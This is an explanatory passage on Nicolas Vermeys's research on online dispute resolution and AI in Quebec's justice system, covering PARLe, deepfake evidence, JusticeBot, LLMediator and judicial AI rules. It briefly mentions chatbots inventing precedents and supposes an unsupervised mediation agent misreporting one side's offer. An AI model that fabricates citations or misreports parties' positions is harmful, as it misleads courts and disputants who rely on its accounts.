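### Cheap settlements and the design of the software

The American legal scholar Robert Condlin argues that dispute resolution without legal standards becomes bureaucratic processing, which companies that frequently use the system can capture for their own ends. Vermeys and Acevedo Lanas quote him in support of public funding, but his point also applies to PARLe. The mediator who proposes $75 splits the difference between two offers, and if the consumer was legally entitled to the full $100, she gives up $25 to settle quickly. The flat fee gives mediators no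 reason to force a settlement, but it also doesn't pay them for an extra hour spent on the law.

Vermeys replies that the parties do get legal information. The Office sends consumers a guide with references to legislation and points them to case law on warranties and how long products should last. He also thinks consumers often overestimate their losses. Someone who wrongly believes she has lost $1,000 may take a fair offer of $100 as an insult, so he wants platforms to tell both sides more about how similar claims have ended.

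The published figures can't settle this. Agreements in the 2025 survey were worth $1,005 on average, about half the average claim in the 2020 article, but the two numbers cover different years and different sets of cases, and most users ask for something besides money. A better test would compare PARLe settlements with what small claims judges award for the same kinds of defect. The consumer research project announced in *Publication du rapport de recherche « La justice en ligne comme solution »* set out to check whether a consumer's choice of forum affects the outcome. The project also calls for cheap legal support and a specialised body that can decide consumer cases, which would give the customer another option when an offer is too low.

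Condlin also objects that the fixed categories in forms make people recast their stories in legal terms and leave little room for a complicated dispute. Vermeys and Acevedo Lanas chose forms over free text because free text is hard for people who write poorly and can encourage insults. They also chose forms over blind bidding, in which software compares secret offers, because it handles only money and so can't produce an agreement to repair the refrigerator. They answer the objection by saying that the forms use plain language and that users can upload whatever the forms leave out.

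Vermeys's federal research grant for 2021–2024 was for studying the wider question of how the software design of online courts affects access to justice. Benyekhlef and Pierre-Luc Déziel were his co-researchers, and the Cyberjustice Laboratory also lists the three together in a July 2020 item on research funding from OBVIA, a Quebec observatory on the social effects of AI. PARLe's designers, for example, had to decide which complaints the menus list, when a mediator can step in and whether a consumer must talk to an agent first. Each choice can change who files a claim and what they accept. The laboratory's *Nicolas Vermeys awarded a SSHRC Insight Grant*, last updated in February 2023, gives no results.

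## Artificial intelligence in judging, evidence and legal information

Vermeys set out his detailed arguments about AI in the justice system between 2018 and 2020, before chatbots could write a legal argument on request. Since then he has mostly discussed the subject in interviews and on panels, and has helped lead the Laboratory's work on a tool for mediators. His older work is mainly about software that scores people or sorts data, and some of it doesn't apply to software that generates text.

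### The 2018 article

In *A Legal Perspective on the Trials and Tribulations of AI*, Giuffrida, Lederer and Vermeys (2018) ask who should be liable when AI causes harm and how AI can flourish in a society that protects rights. Vermeys was then a visiting professor at William & Mary Law School in Virginia, where his co-authors ran a centre for court technology. The article advises caution about new laws, so it is relevant that Cisco, which sells networking equipment, funded their grant.

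The article discusses largely the same liability issues as the French one Vermeys published that year. Its own main claim is that AI systems belong to a "technological ecosystem" in which each system takes in data from many others, so a lawyer who examines one device alone will often miss the cause of a failure. For example, Google's search engine once gave the false answer that Barack Obama was a Muslim. The algorithm had worked as designed but had drawn on websites with false information. An expert can, at least in theory, read a program's code, but it may be impossible to check all the data the program took from the internet.

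In the article's courtroom example, a judge about to sentence an offender consults software that predicts whether the person will reoffend. Some of these tools predicted higher rates of reoffending for African Americans. Giuffrida and colleagues write that a wrong prediction could result from a defect in the algorithm, a defect in the data, or a biased justice system that the software reflects accurately. Better programming would fix only a defect in the algorithm.

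They also note that a judge may not know how software reached its answer, either because a company keeps the algorithm secret or because even the programmers can't explain the result. A legislature can order the company to disclose the algorithm, but that solves only the first problem. They therefore expect that a duty to explain every AI decision, which politicians were starting to call for, would be hard to meet.

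The point about data still holds, but the article's picture of AI in court is dated. It describes a court consulting a specialised tool, whereas litigants, lawyers and judges can now all use general chatbots themselves. A chatbot can also invent a precedent that appears nowhere in its data, so false data isn't the only source of false answers. In one way this is an easier problem than the biased score, since anyone can look up whether a case exists. The article also repeats a badly outdated comparison by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who said most AI systems were about as intelligent as a frog.

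### Forged documents and deepfakes

The Cyberjustice Laboratory lists two relevant talks by Vermeys under 2020. One, listed by title only, was on how AI affects judges and their work. The other, for the Canadian Institute for the Administration of Justice, was on forged electronic evidence. Its slides, Vermeys's *Faux documents, mystification et Hypertrucage* (2019), date from December 2019. The years the Laboratory gives are sometimes too late. It also lists under 2020 a talk on AI, *Technology update* by Vermeys, Embley and Graski (2019), that the three gave to court managers in Las Vegas in July 2019.

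In the forgery talk, Vermeys discusses written documents, then images, then video. A written document can be false in its content or in its source. He illustrates false content with an AI text generator that its makers had held back for fear of misuse, and false source with email spoofing, where a message appears to come from another person's address. For images, he uses a website that generates photographs of people who don't exist. For video, he discusses deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings made with deep learning.

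Under Canadian law, a party can introduce an electronic document without proving that forgery was impossible. The Canada Evidence Act requires the party to produce evidence that could support a finding that the document is what it appears to be. Under Quebec's 2001 statute on information technology, the party also doesn't have to prove that the technology behind the document preserved its integrity, unless the opponent shows that someone probably altered the document. In *Benisty c. Kloda* (2018), the Quebec Court of Appeal read this rule narrowly, as presuming that the technology can keep a document intact, not that a particular document is intact.

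Vermeys's slides illustrate the test with *Pruneau c. Beaulieu*, a 2010 Court of Québec case. One party produced emails from Beaulieu, who suggested that they were fakes. He argued that emails are very easy to fabricate and that he always wrote his in capital letters. The judge looked at the messages' content and chronology and found that they had every sign of being real. Beaulieu had offered no evidence of forgery, so the judge didn't believe him.

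The judge thus asked whether the emails fitted together and whether anyone had a specific reason to doubt them. This was sensible in 2010, when forging a long and consistent correspondence took real effort. A language model can now do it in seconds, so consistency is weaker evidence. The test is also weak when the dispute is about who sent a message. In *Vandal c. Salvas* (2005), also in the slides, the defendant denied sending some emails but admitted that the address was his. The court accepted that he had sent them, but a spoofed email would also show his real address.

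The courts can't drop the requirement of specific evidence, though. If saying "that could be AI" were enough, anyone could get rid of a genuine recording that hurt their case. But a real victim of a deepfake may need an expert to prove it's fake, and many can't afford one.

In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, the national body for federally appointed judges, published a guide to help judges spot deepfakes in evidence, as Vernier (2026) reports in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*. The Laboratory is comparing how well people and AI detect synthetic images, and studying how to present a detector's result to a judge. The second question may matter more, because a judge who hears that an image is "90% likely to be fake" also needs to know how often the detector mistakes real photographs for fakes.

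### JusticeBot

JusticeBot users answer a series of questions that lead to legal information for their situation. The Cyberjustice Laboratory developed the tool with Quebec's housing tribunal and the legal aid office for Montreal and Laval, according to the Laboratory's *JusticeBot* (2021). Tenants and landlords have been able to use it from the tribunal's website since July 2020, according to the Laboratory's *Un robot répondra à vos questions en matière de consommation* (2023). By 2023, the Laboratory was planning to extend it to consumer and privacy problems.

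JusticeBot's questions follow routes laid out in advance, so it is much less likely than a chatbot to invent a rule, but it can't help with a problem that nobody has mapped. Users also have to find the right starting point, which is hard if they don't know the legal name of their problem. The Laboratory has built a feature that takes people to the relevant point in a route, but had not added it to the public version by summer 2026, according to its project sheets for that season (Cyberjustice Laboratory, *LLMediator*, 2026). It was also working on a switch between French and English and on prototypes that use generative AI to choose a route and to draft new ones. The Laboratory plans to study access to justice empirically in the long term, so it is too early to say how much JusticeBot helps people.

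Vermeys's known role in JusticeBot is mostly as a spokesman. Mark Likhten and Hannes Westermann presented the project in 2021, and the 2026 sheet credits Westermann and another colleague with the unreleased feature. Radio-Canada's evening news interviewed Vermeys for a report that the Cyberjustice Laboratory announced on 30 March 2026 under a headline about JusticeBot. In its title for the video, Radio-Canada warned that using AI in court carries risks, but this summary doesn't establish which risks Vermeys had in mind.

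### LLMediator

Vermeys has a clearer role in LLMediator, an online platform on which two parties and a human mediator write to each other. A large language model follows the conversation, looks for changes in emotion and suggests what the mediator might say next. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *LLMediator Receives Major Funding to Transform Online Mediation* (2026) calls it a "co-pilot" for mediators and says it is meant mainly for common, low-intensity disputes such as small claims. LLMediator lets the parties write freely, while PARLe relies on forms. The Laboratory has also experimented with using the model to reword hostile messages.

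The $100,000 announced in April 2026 funds a project, led by Benyekhlef, on whether a language model can mediate complex cases. IVADO (2026), the Montreal AI research consortium that awarded the money, lists Vermeys as a co-investigator, with Laurence Marquis and Westermann. It also says that Benyekhlef and Vermeys led the platform's development.

The main published test is *Robots in the Middle* (2024), by Jinzhe Tan and colleagues, including Benyekhlef but not Vermeys. They asked language models and people to choose a type of intervention and write the mediator's message for the same 50 invented disputes. In a blind comparison, evaluators rated the model's choice as good as or better than the human's in 62% of cases, and its message in 84%. These results are encouraging for a drafting tool, but the study involved no real parties, so it doesn't show that disputants would settle more often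 or on fairer terms.

In summer 2026 the Laboratory was adding a module that builds a timeline from both sides' accounts, points out gaps and contradictions, and requests missing evidence. The Laboratory planned to evaluate the module on simulated disputes before testing it with mediators on real or nearly real cases.

A separate project, MediationAgent, talks to each party in turn and prepares documents between conversations, so the parties may never meet. LLMediator lets a human mediator catch a bad suggestion before the parties see it, but MediationAgent has no such check. If it misreports one side's offer, the other side may never find out. It can also search the web for legal information, which exposes it to the false data that worried Vermeys and his co-authors in 2018. The Laboratory's goal for the summer was a prototype that mediates between two simulated parties.

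### Which tasks a judge may hand over

In July 2024, Vermeys made his most direct comment on human and machine roles since the arrival of chatbots. TVA Nouvelles' *Intelligence artificielle* (2024) reports that he agrees with Catherine Claveau, then head of the Quebec Bar, that there will always have to be a human in the loop. It also reports that he sees AI mostly as a different way for people in the justice system to manage their time. The headline's claim that robots will "never" replace humans in law is TVA's wording, not a quotation from him.

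Official guidance takes a similar position. Under the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, judges may never delegate their power to decide, according to the Comité d'action's *Répertoire d'initiatives IA dans les tribunaux*, a directory of AI projects in Canadian courts. The Council's October 2026 update classifies uses of AI as permitted, limited or forbidden. Quebec's four main courts also adopted guidelines for their own judges in 2026, which L'Écho de Laval's *Les juges en chef émettent des directives strictes aux juges* describes as strict directives on generative AI.

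It is harder to say where preparing a case ends and deciding it begins. A judge might ask AI to summarize a 2,000-page file, find the relevant precedents and draft a judgment. She formally decides the case by signing the draft, but if the summary left out a crucial letter, the software has influenced the outcome more than she knows. Vermeys's idea of AI as time management doesn't settle this, because it depends on which tasks the judge hands over. Scheduling hearings is safe to delegate, but reading the evidence mostly isn't, unless she checks the documents herself on every point that could change the result.

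The Superior Court of Québec has begun to test such uses. The court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) explains that some of its judges were already using AI on their own, without supervision, when it decided to run a controlled trial. Twenty-two volunteers, about 11% of the court's judges, took part between December 2025 and March 2026. The court's *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes three groups in staggered phases. The volunteers were probably keener on AI than their colleagues, so the trial is better evidence of how judges who want these tools use them than of what would happen if every judge had them.

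A ban on delegating decisions also does not prevent some errors. In March 2026, defendants appealing a Quebec judgment of more than $120 million alleged that it cited Supreme Court of Canada cases that don't exist. National's *Where's the source for this?* notes that nobody has confirmed AI was involved. If it was, the judge could still have decided every issue personally and trusted a false citation. Judges therefore need a duty to check sources as well as a rule against delegation.

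In *Déléguer l'autorité au système ?*, Eltis (2024) warns more generally that judges could gradually give up part of their role to AI systems and that courts could come to depend on the private firms behind those systems. This fits with the 2018 article's point about trade secrets, since a court can't properly supervise a tool if the seller won't reveal how it works.

Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England, would allow much more. He thinks AI could resolve many civil cases and that the question is how far to go, according to Nacer (2026) in *Un juge britannique veut confier des affaires civiles à l'IA*. Vermeys and Benyekhlef's reply to critics of online dispute resolution, that the existing courts exclude far more people, gives Vos some support. For someone with a $500 claim who will never see a judge, an AI decision may be better than none, provided both sides agree to it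 and can appeal to a human. The argument is much weaker for cases that judges already hear, or where someone could lose their home.

### Invented citations

In October 2025, in *Specter Aviation*, the Superior Court ordered a man who represented himself to pay $5,000 because his filings contained invented citations. The judge relied on article 342 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which allows a court to penalise serious breaches in how someone conducts a case. The law firm Lavery believes this was the first time a Quebec court had used the article against unverified use of AI. Penalties elsewhere in Canada were smaller. One litigant without a lawyer had to pay $200 for the time spent checking citations, and the Federal Court ordered a lawyer to pay $100 personally.

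The ruling concerns procedure rather than civil liability, but it fits the cost test that Vermeys described in 2004. Looking up a case takes a few minutes, while a false one can take up hours of the opponent's and the judge's time, so checking is a reasonable precaution. Checking is harder for someone without a lawyer, who may not know where to look or how to tell whether a real case supports the argument.

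Penalties don't seem to have ended the problem. *L'IA et les tribunaux* (Vernier, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Superior Court's chief justice, Marie-Anne Paquette, described files that looked better, ran longer and were full of false citations. She called the pressure on the system "very concrete". Vermeys's 2024 remark about time needs qualifying, because AI saves time for whoever writes a document but can take more time from everyone who has to check it.

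### Regulation and innovation

Vermeys took part in two events in Madrid in February 2026. On the 23rd, he joined Benyekhlef and others at Casa de América for a round table on digital rights in Canada and the European Union, which The Diplomat in Spain announced in *Digital rights*. Two days later, he sat on a panel about the place of AI in the future of justice at a seminar held by Spain's Centre for Political and Constitutional Studies (CEPC). CEPC's programme, *Justicia digital e IA* (2026), also lists Simón Casal, who directed the film *Justicia artificial*.

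Spanish media then reported that Canada and Spain defended the idea that regulation drives innovation and wanted Europe to invest more. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *In the News* lists these reports jointly under Benyekhlef, Vermeys and their colleague Valentin Callipel, so they are evidence of a message the group shared, but not of what Vermeys himself argued.

The 2018 article does give a view under his name, and it is more cautious. Giuffrida and colleagues worry that existing liability rules could stifle AI while legislators consider how to change them, but they also worry about hasty new laws. In 1995 Utah passed a law on digital signatures that required a particular technology. The technology turned out to be a poor choice, and the state repealed the law in 2006. They point out that legislatures passed few laws specifically for the internet and that courts mostly applied or adapted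 existing rules. They suggest starting the same way with AI. A legislature should ask:

1. Which rights does it want to protect?
2. What risks does AI pose to them?
3. How well does current law reduce those risks?
4. What new risks would applying current law create?
5. What costs and trade-offs does current law impose?

They also consider regulating through the software itself. For example, a programmer can make a self-driving car obey the speed limit, so nobody has to punish speeding. But they doubt this will work reliably for systems that keep learning, since these may depart from their original instructions.

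This position is compatible with the message from Madrid, because the effect of regulation depends on the kind of rule. Utah's law failed because it was tied to a particular technology. By contrast, the "notice and takedown" rules, another of the article's examples, made it less risky to run an online service. Under these rules, an internet company avoids liability for what its users post if it removes unlawful material promptly once notified. The examples don't show how common each outcome is, since they were chosen to illustrate a point and the article doesn't compare innovation under stricter and looser laws.

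Some regulation probably helps, at least in the courts. A judge who doesn't know whether she may use a tool will either avoid it or use it quietly, as some Superior Court judges were doing before the pilot. Clear rules on permitted uses let cautious judges try the tool and let the court learn from their mistakes.
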